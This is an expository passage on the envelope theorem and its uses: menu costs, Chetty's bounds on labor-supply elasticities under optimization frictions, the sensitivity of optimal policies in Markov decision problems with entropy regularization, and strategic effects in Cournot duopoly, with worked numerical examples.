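If all the firms had raised their prices by the same percentage as the money supply, m would have stayed at 1 and employment would not have changed. The envelope argument covers only the effect of a firm's price on its own profit, not the effects on workers or customers, because no firm sets its price to suit them. At the starting point each unit sells for 1 and costs 0.67 to make, so each additional unit is worth about 0.33 more to buyers than its cost. Gregory Mankiw made a similar point in the same year about "menu costs", the small costs of changing a price.

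The argument is weaker for deep recessions because the loss grows with the square of the shock. Doubling the rise in the money supply from 5 to 10 per cent quadruples the firm's loss, and a firm that stands to lose a substantial share of its profit has good reason to reconsider its price.

The argument requires a firm's profit to be differentiable in its own price. If many firms sell identical goods, a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses all its customers. Its profit drops abruptly, so failing to follow a fall in the market price causes a large loss. The argument therefore suits markets where a slightly higher price drives away only some buyers. It also takes other firms' behaviour as given, so analysing how firms respond when others keep their old prices requires game theory.

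### What choices reveal when people tolerate small losses

If small departures from the best choice reduce utility only slightly, an economist learns less about people's preferences from their choices than the standard model suggests. *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions* (Chetty 2012) turns this into a method of inference and applies it to the effect of taxes on work. The method concerns the price elasticity e, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. It allows people to depart from their best choice for any reason, such as inattention or the cost of switching, provided the average loss is at most a share t of what they would ideally spend on the good.

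Let x\* be the best quantity at price p. Near x\*, the loss from buying x instead is about half the curvature of utility times (x − x\*)². By the implicit function formula, a price rise of one unit lowers the best quantity by 1 divided by this curvature. With elasticity e, the same price rise lowers it by ex\*/p. The curvature is therefore p/(ex\*), and as a share of spending px\* the loss is

((x − x\*)/x\*)²/(2e).

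Setting this equal to t shows how far demand can stray. Measured in logarithms, which for small gaps are close to percentage differences, the gap is at most

√(2et).

If the price elasticity of demand e is 1 and the loss t is limited to 1 per cent of spending on the good, a person's choice can differ from the best one by up to √(2et) = √0.02, or about 14 per cent in either direction. Someone who would ideally spend 100 on the good can spend 86 or 114 and lose only about 1. If demand is less elastic, with e = 0.1, the gap is at most 4.5 per cent, because a person who hardly responds to prices must care a good deal about the exact quantity.

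An economist usually estimates e from the response to a change in price. Suppose the log of the price changes by Δ, and the economist observes an elasticity of ê. In the worst case, people stray as far as they can one way before the change and the other way after it, so that

ê = e ± 2√(2et)/Δ.

Solving this quadratic equation for e gives the lowest and highest true elasticities consistent with ê:

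e = ê + (4t/Δ²)(1 ± ρ), where ρ = √(1 + êΔ²/(2t)).

For an observed elasticity of 0.2 and t = 1 per cent, a price change of 0.2 is consistent with any true elasticity between about 0.02 and 2.4. A price change of 0.4 narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.85. Large price changes are much more informative because they move the best choice well outside the range that people might tolerate. The lower bound is positive whenever the observed response is positive, since at e = 0 demand could not differ from the best choice at all.

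If the observed response is zero, the highest consistent elasticity is 8t/Δ². Equivalently, we can be sure of seeing a response only if people who start at their optimum would lose more than 4t by ignoring the price change. Chetty explains in the article's supplement that the factor of four arises because someone may start on one side of the old optimum and end on the other side of the new one without changing their purchases. If a gap of d causes a loss of t, the optimum has moved by 2d, and a gap of 2d causes a loss of 4t.

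Yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy a car or take a job, leave much less room for error. A person who tolerates a loss of 1 per cent of the price will decide wrongly only if the item is worth between 99 and 101 per cent of the price to them. With an elasticity of 1, total demand can therefore differ from its optimal level by only about 1 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a continuous choice. For a price change of 0.2 and an observed elasticity of 0.2, the true elasticity lies between 0.18 and 0.22. This range would be wider if people close to indifference tolerated larger losses than others, which the calculation assumes they do not.

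### The evidence on hours of work

Studies that follow workers through tax reforms usually find that employed people barely change their hours, whereas comparisons between countries with different taxes suggest a larger effect. The effect is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in hours per 1 per cent change in the after-tax wage, with workers compensated for the change in their income. Chetty asked whether the two sets of findings could be reconciled if workers tolerate small losses from not adjusting their hours.

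The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows how small the loss from keeping the old choice can be. It raised the share of each additional dollar that people kept by 15 to 20 per cent for those with incomes below $100,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone earning $100,000 would have had to earn $13,000 more before tax to reach the new optimum. The gain, after allowing for the extra effort, would have been $1,000 a year, and searching for that much extra work could easily cost more. Someone earning $200,000 would have lost about $4,500 a year by ignoring the reform, nearly 3 per cent of net earnings, and the highest earners were the ones who responded in the short run.

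Keeping the old choice can lose a person much more when the decision is whether to work than when it is how many hours to work. When the US expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for people with low earnings, in the 1990s, a person already earning $5,000 received about $1,000 more without changing their hours. Adjusting their hours would have added only about $50. Someone who had been indifferent between taking such a job and not working had to start work to get the $1,000. Most studies found that the expansion drew people into work and had almost no effect on the hours of those already employed.

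Chetty collected fifteen estimates of the elasticity for employed people, averaging 0.15, from studies of hours and of taxable income. For any tolerated loss t, each estimate gives a range of possible true elasticities. If the true elasticity is the same everywhere, it must lie in all of these ranges. At t = 1 per cent of net earnings, the ranges overlap from 0.28 to 0.54, or from 0.23 to 0.61 after allowing for sampling error. At t = 5 per cent, they overlap from 0.15 to 1.23.

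As the tolerated loss t shrinks, the overlap narrows and then disappears. Just before it disappears, at t = 0.5 per cent, it is a single point, an elasticity of 0.33. In a made-up example, one study finds an elasticity of 0 from a wage change of 0.2, and another finds 0.4 from a wage change of 0.6. Their ranges first touch at the average of the two estimates, weighted by the size of the wage changes, which is (0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.3. This takes a tolerated loss of only 0.15 per cent, so a loss that few people would notice is enough to explain the gap between the estimates.

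The average estimate in two cross-country studies is also 0.33. But small losses can't reconcile the estimates for the decision whether to work. People would have to tolerate losing 18 per cent of their net earnings, so the groups in those studies, such as single mothers and other workers, probably do respond differently.

These numbers depend on a model in which people would choose their hours freely if nothing got in the way. Chetty says that the bounds hold only if this frictionless model is right, and that his version omits the skills people gain by working, limits on borrowing, and uncertainty. He also assumes that one elasticity applies to everyone in the fifteen studies and that each study measures the response without bias. The whole calculation depends on the curvature of utility, which he derives from the elasticity under these assumptions.

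### How much do people tolerate?

Chetty treated 1 per cent as a plausible benchmark for t and did not estimate it. *Estimating Adjustment Frictions Using Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and Sacks, 2020) measures the cost of adjusting earnings by looking at people who keep their earnings at the threshold where a tax or benefit rule starts to take a larger share of each additional dollar. When the rule becomes milder, fewer people should stay at the threshold, and the higher the cost of adjusting, the smaller the drop. *Estimating the Welfare Cost of Labor Supply Frictions* (Bergstrom, Dodds and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method gives a cost of 0.5 to 2 per cent of average earnings when applied to a rule that reduces US pension benefits for people who work.

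Bergstrom and colleagues' own estimate is far larger. By the envelope theorem, the cost of departing from ideal hours has zero slope at the ideal, so they can find the cost by integrating its curvature twice. As a share of income, it equals the share of an extra dollar left after tax, times the squared percentage gap in hours, divided by twice the elasticity. This is the same quadratic loss as Chetty's, but they measure the gap directly, from American and German surveys that asked people how many hours they work and how many they would like to work.

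With an elasticity of 0.13, estimated from German tax changes, the average cost is about 20 per cent of income. With an elasticity of 1, it is 7 per cent in the American data and 4 per cent in the German data. When people's mistakes about their tax rates are included, the cost is at least 10 per cent whatever the elasticity. Part of the difference from earlier studies arises because the cost grows with the square of the distance from ideal hours. Three separate obstacles that each push hours 1 per cent further from the ideal together cost nine times as much as one of them, so studies of a single obstacle understate the total.

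If people tolerate a loss of 10 per cent, Chetty's ranges are so wide that they are almost useless. For a price change of 0.4 and an observed elasticity of 0.2, the true elasticity could be anything from 0.01 to 5.4. The survey answers are weak evidence because respondents face no consequences for the ideal hours they name, and some may forget that fewer hours mean less pay. The quadratic formula is less reliable for large gaps.

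However, evidence that does not rely on such a survey question points in the same direction. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023) find in *Work Hours Mismatch* that workers' hours differ from their optimal hours by about 15 per cent on average. Workers would need a 12 per cent higher wage from their current employer to be as well off as in a job with ideal hours. By Chetty's formula, a gap of 15 per cent with an elasticity of 0.33 costs 3.4 per cent of net earnings. The average cost would be higher if gaps vary between workers, because the cost rises more than proportionally with the gap.

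Large tax changes can narrow the range of possible elasticities even when t is uncertain. *Bunching and Non-Bunching at Kink Points of the Swedish Tax Schedule* studies a threshold where the log of the after-tax share of earnings changed by up to 0.456. Wage earners did not cluster there, and the estimated elasticity is precisely zero. At t = 1 per cent, 8t/Δ² gives a maximum elasticity of about 0.38 for this change, which still allows Chetty's 0.33 but rules out the upper part of his range.

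Temporary tax holidays have had mixed effects on how much people work. When Swiss cantons changed their tax systems around 2000, they left up to two years of income untaxed, which raised after-tax pay at the margin by 25 to 30 per cent. Martinez, Saez and Siegenthaler (2018), in *Intertemporal Labor Supply Substitution?*, found an elasticity of only 0.025. In Iceland, where income earned in 1987 went untaxed, Sigurdsson (2025), in *Labor Supply Responses and Adjustment Frictions*, found an elasticity of 0.4 for people already working, mostly because of workers with flexible hours. *The Norwegian tax holiday* (Sigurdsson 2024) uses surveys from a similar holiday in Norway, in which 80 per cent of adults knew about the holiday and a fifth worked more. Most people who did not respond appear to have had difficulty adjusting their hours or their time outside work.

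Under Chetty's simplest utility function, in which a temporary wage change has the same effect as a permanent one, the Swiss result is consistent with a frictionless elasticity as high as 1.3 if people tolerate a loss of 1 per cent. Martinez and colleagues argue instead that predicting how hours respond to a short boom requires the response with obstacles included, because workers face the same obstacles in a boom. The frictionless elasticity matters more for the effect of a permanent tax, after people have had time to change jobs.

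Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2023), in *Micro vs Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, question the frictionless model. Many salaried people who work harder don't earn more until they win a promotion or move to another firm. In Danish records, pay jumps at these moments while hours change smoothly. After a 2009 reform cut the top marginal tax rate by about 11 percentage points, people who changed jobs had an elasticity of about 0.5, while those who stayed did not respond. The overall short-run elasticity is about 0.2.

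Chetty's method and the Danish model both imply that short-run estimates are too low, but for different reasons. In Chetty's account, people who did not respond gave up a small gain. In the Danish model, many of them may have already changed their effort, but their pay had not yet caught up. The loss needed to reconcile short-run and long-run estimates would then partly reflect the delay in pay, and overstate how much people are willing to lose to keep an old choice.

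## Decisions that unfold over time

Someone who works for a promotion gives up leisure now for higher pay later, so how hard they should work this year depends on what they will do in later years. Models of such choices add a state, which describes the situation at the start of each period, such as a person's savings or a firm's most recent output. In each period, the chooser takes an action and receives a reward. The action, perhaps together with chance, determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

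Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per period, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so rewards of r₀, r₁, r₂, … are worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in total. A reward of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

The value V(s) is now the highest expected total attainable from state s. If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the value satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

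V(s) = the maximum over a of [R(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state].

The bracket is the action value Q(s, a), the total from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal strategy picks an action with the highest action value in every state.

For example, suppose the price-taking firm with profit θx − x² must also pay (x − k)² to change its output from last period's level k to x. The state is k, and x becomes the next period's state. At a price of 1 and with γ = 0.9, the best strategy is approximately x = 0.393k + 0.304, and V(k) = 2.5 − 0.607(k − 0.5)². Output moves gradually towards 0.5, the best output when changing it costs nothing.

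### The slope of the value in the state

The state plays the role of the parameter θ from the earlier sections, so one can ask how fast V changes with it. The textbook method of differentiating the first-order condition fails here because the objective in the Bellman equation contains V, which has not yet been shown to be differentiable. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Dynamic Optimization* call this approach "going in circles". Benveniste and Scheinkman (1979) resolved this difficulty for concave problems in *On the Differentiability of the Value Function in Dynamic Models of Economics*.

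The value function V is concave if the reward F(s, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ is jointly concave in s and s′, and the feasible pairs (s, s′) form a convex set. Averaging the best plans from two starting states then gives a feasible plan from the average state, and that plan's total reward is at least the average of the two original totals.

Now let s\* be the best next state from s₀, and consider a chooser who moves to s\* from any starting state s near s₀ and acts optimally afterwards. This chooser's total is

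W(s) = F(s, s\*) + γV(s\*).

W equals V at s₀ and never exceeds it nearby. It also has a derivative at s₀ whenever F does, because the term γV(s\*) is a constant. Since W touches V from below, Milgrom and Segal's comparison puts the slope of W at s₀ between the left and right slopes of V, with the right slope at least as large as the left. Concavity makes the right slope at most as large as the left, so the two are equal, and

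V′(s₀) = ∂F/∂s at (s₀, s\*).

*On the Differentiability of the Value Function* (Oyama, 2013) gives this proof. Benveniste and Scheinkman relied on a more advanced theorem from convex analysis.

For the firm, the formula gives V′(k) = 2(x − k), the rate at which a higher k reduces this period's adjustment cost. At k = 0.2 the best output is 0.382, so V′ is 0.364. If k were 0.3 instead, a firm that still produced 0.382 would gain 0.0264, and a firm that adjusted its whole plan would gain 0.0304. If k were 0.1, the first firm would lose 0.0464 and the second would lose 0.0425. A higher k changes the firm's best output in every later period, but these adjustments have no first-order effect on V.

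The formula also removes V from the first-order condition. That condition is ∂F/∂s′ + γV′(s′) = 0, and replacing V′(s′) with the slope of the next period's reward gives the Euler equation. For the firm it reads

θ − 2x − 2(x − k) + 2γ(x′ − x) = 0,

where x′ is next period's output. The last term is the saving in next period's adjustment cost from producing more now.

The proof requires s\* to remain feasible from states near s₀. Otherwise V can have a kink, as in the earlier problem of maximising x subject to x ≤ θ and x ≤ 1. Textbooks often assume instead that s\* is in the interior of the feasible set at s₀. Oyama shows that this is not enough when feasible sets are not all convex. For example, if the feasible next states from s are those at least |s| away from zero, then zero is in the interior of the feasible set at s = 0 but infeasible from every other state.

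Later work relaxed the assumption of concavity. Hosoya describes a theorem by Mordukhovich and Sagara that applies to problems involving chance. It uses the Clarke differential, a generalised slope that exists for every Lipschitz function. *Generalized Envelope Theorems* covers dynamic problems without concavity and models with discrete choices.

### A small change in every reward

Suppose that every reward R(s, a) changes by at most δ, while the states, the actions and the chances of moving between states remain the same. For any fixed strategy, the total changes by at most

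δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

Choosing a strategy is a single choice from a fixed feasible set, so the static arguments apply with δ/(1 − γ) in place of δ. The highest attainable total, V, changes by at most δ/(1 − γ) in every state. The strategy that was optimal before the change falls short of the new optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, V changes by at most 1 and the loss is at most 2.

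A commuter who chooses between two routes every day can reach both limits. Suppose each route is worth 1 a day, so that V = 100, and the commuter always takes route A. If A's value then falls to 0.99 and B's rises to 1.01, V rises to 101, but the commuter who stays with A gets only 99.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the first limit for action values directly from the Bellman equation. Let Δ be the largest change in any action value. The reward changes by at most δ, and the value of the next state changes by at most Δ, so Δ ≤ δ + γΔ. Rearranging gives Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

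These limits grow without bound as γ approaches 1, but so do the totals. If rewards are about 1 per period, a loss of 2 is 2 per cent of a total of 100, and the same δ allows a 2 per cent loss at any γ. Some problems therefore use the average reward per period instead of a discounted total. *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (2025) studies a case in which the next state depends only on the action, so repeating one action forever is optimal. If the rewards and transition probabilities then change by an amount of order ε, repeating that action still gives an average within order ε of the best.

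In discounted problems, errors in the chances of moving between states can affect value much more than errors in rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of any set of next states changes by at most η. Since V differs by at most 1/(1 − γ) between states, each step adds an error of at most γη/(1 − γ), and over time these errors add up to at most γη/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, this bound is 9.9, compared with 0.1 for a change of 0.001 in every reward.

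Sometimes the change is a subsidy the chooser receives each period they take a particular action. Under a fixed strategy, the expected discounted total is linear in the subsidy, with a slope equal to the expected discounted number of periods in which they take that action. V is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex in the subsidy and its slope is at most 1/(1 − γ). *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) proves both properties for choosers who cannot observe the state and have only probabilities for it.

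### When the strategy switches everywhere

Suppose route A is worth 1 a day and route B 0.999, whatever the weather. With γ = 0.99, the best strategy is to take A in every state, and V = 100. If B's value rises by 0.002 to 1.001, the best strategy is to take B in every state, but V rises only to 100.1. A commuter who stays with A gets 0.1 less than the optimum.

The best action in a state can change more easily when the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest action values, is small. Since a change of at most δ in the rewards moves each action value by at most δ/(1 − γ), the best action can change only where the gap is no larger than 2δ/(1 − γ). If there are finitely many states and actions and every gap is positive, a small enough change leaves the optimal strategy unchanged. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses this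 fact to study problems whose rewards and transitions drift over time.

Action gaps are often small because one bad action may do little lasting harm. Taking route B for one day lowers the commuter's reward by 0.001, since they can return to A the next day. Someone who must choose permanently between jobs worth 1 and 0.999 per period has a gap of 0.1, a hundred times as large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the test requires a gap above 2, so neither choice passes. The test is stricter than necessary for the commuter. Both routes lead to the same next day, so later rewards cancel and a gap above 2δ is enough to keep the best action the same.

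When two actions tie exactly, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can change the choice abruptly. Xu proves this by working backwards from the action values. The proof takes a state in which several actions tie and raises the value of one of them by ε, leaving the others unchanged. The Bellman equation then determines the rewards that would produce these values, and those rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1 + γ)ε. Under the new rewards, the raised action is the only optimal one, however small ε is. If the chooser had been picking at random among n tied actions, the probability of choosing that action jumps from 1/n to 1.

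Xu applies this to language models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, many different texts earn the same reward, so a small penalty for length or a small bonus for format could change the model's behaviour a great deal. Xu cites experiments in which behaviour changed after such adjustments. However, the theorems apply to exactly optimal strategies, and training may not find one, so the training process itself could also have caused the observed changes.

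### Strongly concave rewards

When the action is a number or a list of numbers, curvature can prevent such jumps. Suppose that F remains concave in s and s′ together after one adds (μ/2) times the squared length of s′. For the firm with adjustment costs, μ = 2. The objective in the Bellman equation, F(s, s′) + γV(s′), is then strongly concave in s′ with constant μ. If every reward changes by at most δ, this objective changes by at most δ + γδ/(1 − γ) = δ/(1 − γ), so the static level bound gives

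move in the best next state ≤ 2√(δ/(μ(1 − γ))).

When γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the firm's next output changes by at most 0.14 for any given starting output. A similar argument applies to strategies computed from an approximate value function. Maldonado, Candido and Pereira (2019), in *Accuracy of policy function approximations for strongly concave recursive problems*, prove that the error in the strategy is at most a constant times a power of the error in the value function.

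If the slopes of the rewards change only slightly, the strategy moves much less than the square root suggests. When the firm's price rises from 1 to 1.1, its best output from any given k rises by 0.030, and its long-run output rises by 0.05. A firm that starts at 0.5 and keeps its old strategy stays at 0.5 and earns a total of 3, while the new best strategy earns 3.0235, so the firm loses 0.0235. If the price rises by only 0.01, a tenth as much, the loss is 0.000235, a hundredth as much, so the loss is second order, as it was without adjustment costs.

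The general result comes from Santos (1998), *Accuracy of Numerical Solutions Using the Euler Equation Residuals*, published in *Econometrica* in 2000. Santos asked how far a computed strategy could be from the optimal one. Economists can check a computed strategy by substituting it into the Euler equation. The residual is the amount by which the equation fails to hold, and it would be zero in every state if the strategy were optimal. Let ε be the largest residual, and let d be the largest distance between the actions of the two strategies.

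By concavity, the loss from the computed strategy is at most the sum over time of the discounted residuals, each multiplied by the distance between the two paths. If paths from the same starting state never drift further apart than Hd, for some constant H, then

loss ≤ Hdε/(1 − γ).

The computed strategy errs by d in some state. Even if the chooser returned to the best strategy in the next period, this error would cost at least (μ/2)d². So (μ/2)d² ≤ Hdε/(1 − γ), and therefore

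d ≤ 2Hε/(μ(1 − γ)) and loss ≤ 2H²ε²/(μ(1 − γ)²).

The error in the strategy is first order in ε and the loss is second order. The proof also requires that optimal paths stay away from the edges of the feasible set.

The same result covers a change in rewards, because the stale strategy can be treated as the computed one. The stale strategy satisfied the old Euler equation exactly, so if the slopes of F in s and in s′ each change by at most κ, its residual in the new equation is at most (1 + γ)κ. The optimal strategy therefore moves by order κ, and the stale strategy loses order κ². For the firm, only the slope in x changes when the price rises by 0.1, so ε = 0.1, and H is about 1.65. The bounds are then 1.65 for the move and 2.7 for the loss, while the true figures are 0.030 and 0.0235. Santos warns that bounds of this kind are usually very conservative. They are a better guide to how the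 errors shrink with ε than to the size of the errors.

The constant H does not always exist. Near an unstable steady state, two almost identical strategies can lead the chooser to different long-run states. For small residuals, Santos also proves a version without H, in which the errors have the same orders but larger constants. This version limits how far the strategy's action can move in each state, but it does not limit how far apart the paths end up.

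Strong concavity also limits how sharply the action varies with the state. Montrucchio (1987), in *Lipschitz continuous policy functions for strongly concave optimization problems*, proves that the optimal strategy is a Lipschitz function of the state when the one-period reward is strongly concave, and gives an estimate of the Lipschitz constant that falls as γ rises. The slope of the firm's output with respect to its output last period is 0.44 when γ = 0.5 and 0.39 when γ = 0.9. A more patient firm is more willing to pay now for a better position later, so its starting point matters less. Santos (1991), in *Smoothness of the Policy Function in Discrete Time Economic Models*, shows that the strategy has a continuous derivative if the reward is also twice continuously differentiable and the optimal path stays away from the edges of the feasible set.

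Engineers face the same question when a control, such as a rocket's thrust, varies continuously in time and must respect limits. Dontchev and Hager (1993), in *Lipschitzian Stability in Nonlinear Control and Optimization*, show that solutions are Lipschitz in the data under coercivity, which plays the role of strong concavity, and a form of independence among the gradients of the binding constraints. They also show that solving the problem in small time steps gives an error in the control of the order of the step length, provided the optimal control doesn't fluctuate without limit. Dontchev, Hager and colleagues (2000), in *On Quantitative Stability in Optimization and Optimal Control*, prove that, for problems with limits on the control, conditions of this type are both necessary and sufficient for the solution and its multipliers to be locally Lipschitz.

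### Smoothing the strategy with an entropy bonus

A choice among a few separate actions has no curvature, but letting the chooser randomise and adding a bonus for randomness creates some. Let p(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s. The entropy of these probabilities is −Σₐ p(a|s) log p(a|s), with natural logarithms. It is zero when the chooser always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum of log n when all n actions are equally likely. In every period, the chooser receives the reward plus τ times the entropy, where τ > 0 is the weight of the bonus.

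With Q and V now including the bonus, the best probabilities in state s maximise the average of Q(s, a) plus τ times the entropy. The first-order condition makes p(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), a formula known as the softmax. Substituting it back gives V(s) = τ × log of the sum over b of exp(Q(s, b)/τ), and therefore

log p(a|s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ.

*Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) calls the equations that link optimal values and probabilities in this way consistency equations.

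Suppose again that every reward changes by at most δ. The bonus depends on the strategy and not on the rewards, so the total from any fixed strategy still changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), and so do V and every action value. The numerator Q(s, a) − V(s) therefore changes by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), and

change in log p(a|s) ≤ 2δ/(τ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the limit is 0.2, so no probability changes by a factor of more than about 1.22. Xu proves that the probability of any set of actions changes by at most δ/(2τ(1 − γ)), which is 0.05 with these numbers. This bound is another form of the slope bound κ/μ. Entropy is strongly concave with constant 1 when distance is measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, so τ replaces μ, and the change in action values replaces κ.

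The weight τ affects only the last step, from action values to probabilities. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) finds the same in average-reward problems where the parameter is the distribution of a large population over states. The bound on the action values does not depend on the entropy weight, and dividing it by the weight gives the bound on the probabilities. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) shows that when a chooser has several rewards, such as speed and energy use, the action values vary continuously with the weights on those rewards. Its proof also uses the factor 1/(1 − γ) to convert a one-step change into a change in the action values.

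The bonus can lower the original reward the chooser earns, since the chooser now maximises the sum of the two. Let π be the best strategy with the bonus and π\* the best one without it. With the bonus included, π does at least as well as π\*. The bonus for π\* is never negative, so the total for π is at least the original reward from π\*. The bonus for π is worth at most τ log n in each period, so on the original reward alone π falls short of π\* by at most τ log n/(1 − γ).

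The table shows both limits for a choice between two actions, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no strategy can earn more than 100 in total.

| Weight τ | Largest change in log p | Largest loss of original reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.69 |

Making τ ten times smaller cuts the possible loss to a tenth but lets the log probabilities move ten times as far. To guarantee that the loss is at most 1 and that every log probability stays within 0.1 of its old value, we can let the rewards change by no more than about 0.000007.

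The commuter does much better than these worst cases. With routes worth 1 and 0.999 and τ = 0.1, the commuter takes route B on 49.75 per cent of days. After B rises to 1.001, this becomes 50.25 per cent, whereas without the bonus it would jump from 0 to 100. Before the change, the commuter loses a total of only 0.05 by randomising, because the routes are almost equally good. If B were worth 0.9, the commuter would still take it on 27 per cent of days and lose 2.7. The bonus therefore reduces the commuter's total value only slightly near a tie, where the original strategy is least stable, and by more where one action is moderately better than the other. For language models, Xu describes the loss as a blurring effect that makes outputs less decisive.

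*Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) uses a similar guarantee for bonuses based on other convex functions of the probabilities, and reduces the weight τ as learning proceeds. This brings the strategy closer to optimal for the original reward. But as τ approaches zero, the limit on the probabilities grows without bound, and a small change in the rewards can again switch the action.

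## Games, where other players respond

The envelope formula assumes that nothing else changes when θ does. In a game, other players may also change their choices, which affect a player's utility. A Nash equilibrium is a list of choices, one for each player, in which each player's choice maximises their own utility given the others' choices.

Suppose two players choose x₁ and x₂, and player 1 has utility u₁(x₁, x₂, θ). Let x₁\*(θ) and x₂\*(θ) now be the equilibrium choices, and let V₁(θ) be player 1's utility in equilibrium. If everything is smooth, the chain rule gives

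V₁′(θ) = (∂u₁/∂x₁) × x₁\*′(θ) + (∂u₁/∂x₂) × x₂\*′(θ) + ∂u₁/∂θ.

The first product is zero because player 1 has chosen x₁ to maximise u₁. The product with x₂\*′(θ) generally isn't zero, because player 2 has chosen x₂ to maximise a different utility function. What remains is

V₁′(θ) = ∂u₁/∂θ + (∂u₁/∂x₂) × x₂\*′(θ).

The term ∂u₁/∂θ is the direct effect, as before, and the other term is the strategic effect. With more players, the strategic effect is a sum of products, one for each choice of each other player. Michael Caputo published an envelope theorem of this kind for Nash equilibria in 1996.

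### The strategic effect in a duopoly

In Cournot competition, firms choose their outputs at the same time, and the price depends on the total. Let two firms produce q₁ and q₂ at unit costs c₁ and c₂, and let the price be 13 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is

(13 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)q₁.

Setting the slope of firm 1's profit in q₁ to zero gives its best response to firm 2's output, q₁ = (13 − c₁ − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives q₁ = (13 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3. When both unit costs are 1, each firm produces 4, the price is 5 and each earns 16.

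If firm 1's unit cost falls by 0.3, to 0.7, firm 1 raises its output to 4.2, firm 2 lowers its output to 3.9, and firm 1's profit rises by 1.64, to 17.64. The direct effect is a saving of 0.3 on each of 4 units, or 1.2. The strategic effect comes from firm 2's cut of 0.1, which raises the price by 0.1 on each of firm 1's 4 units, adding 0.4. The remaining 0.04 is the stale-choice loss, since firm 1 would earn 17.6 if it kept its output at 4 while firm 2 produced 3.9.

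| Cut in firm 1's cost | Direct effect | Strategic effect | Remainder | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.1604 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.64 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 3.36 |

The remainder shrinks with the square of the cost cut, but the strategic effect is always a third of the direct effect. The single-chooser formula therefore leaves out about a quarter of firm 1's gain, however small the cut. It also predicts no change in firm 2's profit, because firm 2's costs have not changed, but that profit falls from 16 to 15.21.

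The strategic effect can also reverse the sign of the total effect. Harks and von Falkenhausen (2013), in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, analyse an example by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. Firm a can sell any amount in its own market at a price of 50. It also competes with firm b in a shared market, where the price is 200 minus their combined sales. Producing q units in total costs a firm q²/2. In equilibrium, both firms sell 50 units in the shared market, firm a sells nothing in its own, and each earns 3750.

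If the price in firm a's own market rises to 55, firm a sells 8 units there and only 47 in the shared market. Firm b responds by raising its output to 51. Firm a's profit falls to 3721.5, although it faces a higher price and sells more units in total. If firm b had kept its output at 50, firm a could have earned 3768.75. The direct effect of the price rise on firm a's profit is zero to first order because firm a sold nothing in its own market at the old price.

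Harks and von Falkenhausen show that when prices fall in a straight line as output rises and costs are convex, a price rise can lower a firm's profit by at most 25 per cent, or 6.25 per cent if there are only two firms. These limits hold for price rises of any size, whereas the derivative formula describes only small ones. The two researchers also give an example with concave price functions in which a price rise eliminates a firm's profit.

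Strategic effects also change the value of relaxing a constraint. Suppose a regulator limits firm 1 in the duopoly to 3 units, with both unit costs at 1. Firm 2 then produces 4.5, and firm 1 earns 13.5. With firm 2's output fixed, the slope of firm 1's profit is 12 − 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which is the Lagrange multiplier. But raising the limit to 3.1 raises firm 1's profit by 0.295, or nearly 3 per unit, because firm 2 cuts its output by 0.05. Caputo (2007), in *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*, proves that the multiplier can differ from the value of a looser limit when firms share a limit on pollution. He calls the multiplier the nonstrategic shadow value because it holds the other players' actions fixed.

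### Changes that the other players cannot see

Other players can respond only to what they know or expect. In the auctions discussed earlier, the plain envelope formula holds for a bidder's equilibrium utility because each bidder's value is private. If one bidder's value turns out higher, the rivals don't know it, so their bids don't change.

Wolpert and Grana (2019), in *How Much Would You Pay to Change a Game before Playing It?*, use this distinction to calculate what a player would pay for a change in θ. If the other players can see whether the player bought the change, the price per unit of a small change is the direct effect plus the strategic effect. If they know the player could buy it but can't see whether the player did, the price is the direct effect alone, provided the player's best response is differentiable.

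In the duopoly, firm 1 would pay up to 1.64 for a cost cut of 0.3 that firm 2 can see. Suppose instead that firm 2 cannot see the cut but expects firm 1 to buy it, and so produces 3.9. Firm 1 earns 17.64 if it buys the cut. If it does not, its best output is 4.05 and it earns 16.40. The hidden cut is therefore worth only about 1.24 to firm 1, close to the direct effect of 1.2.

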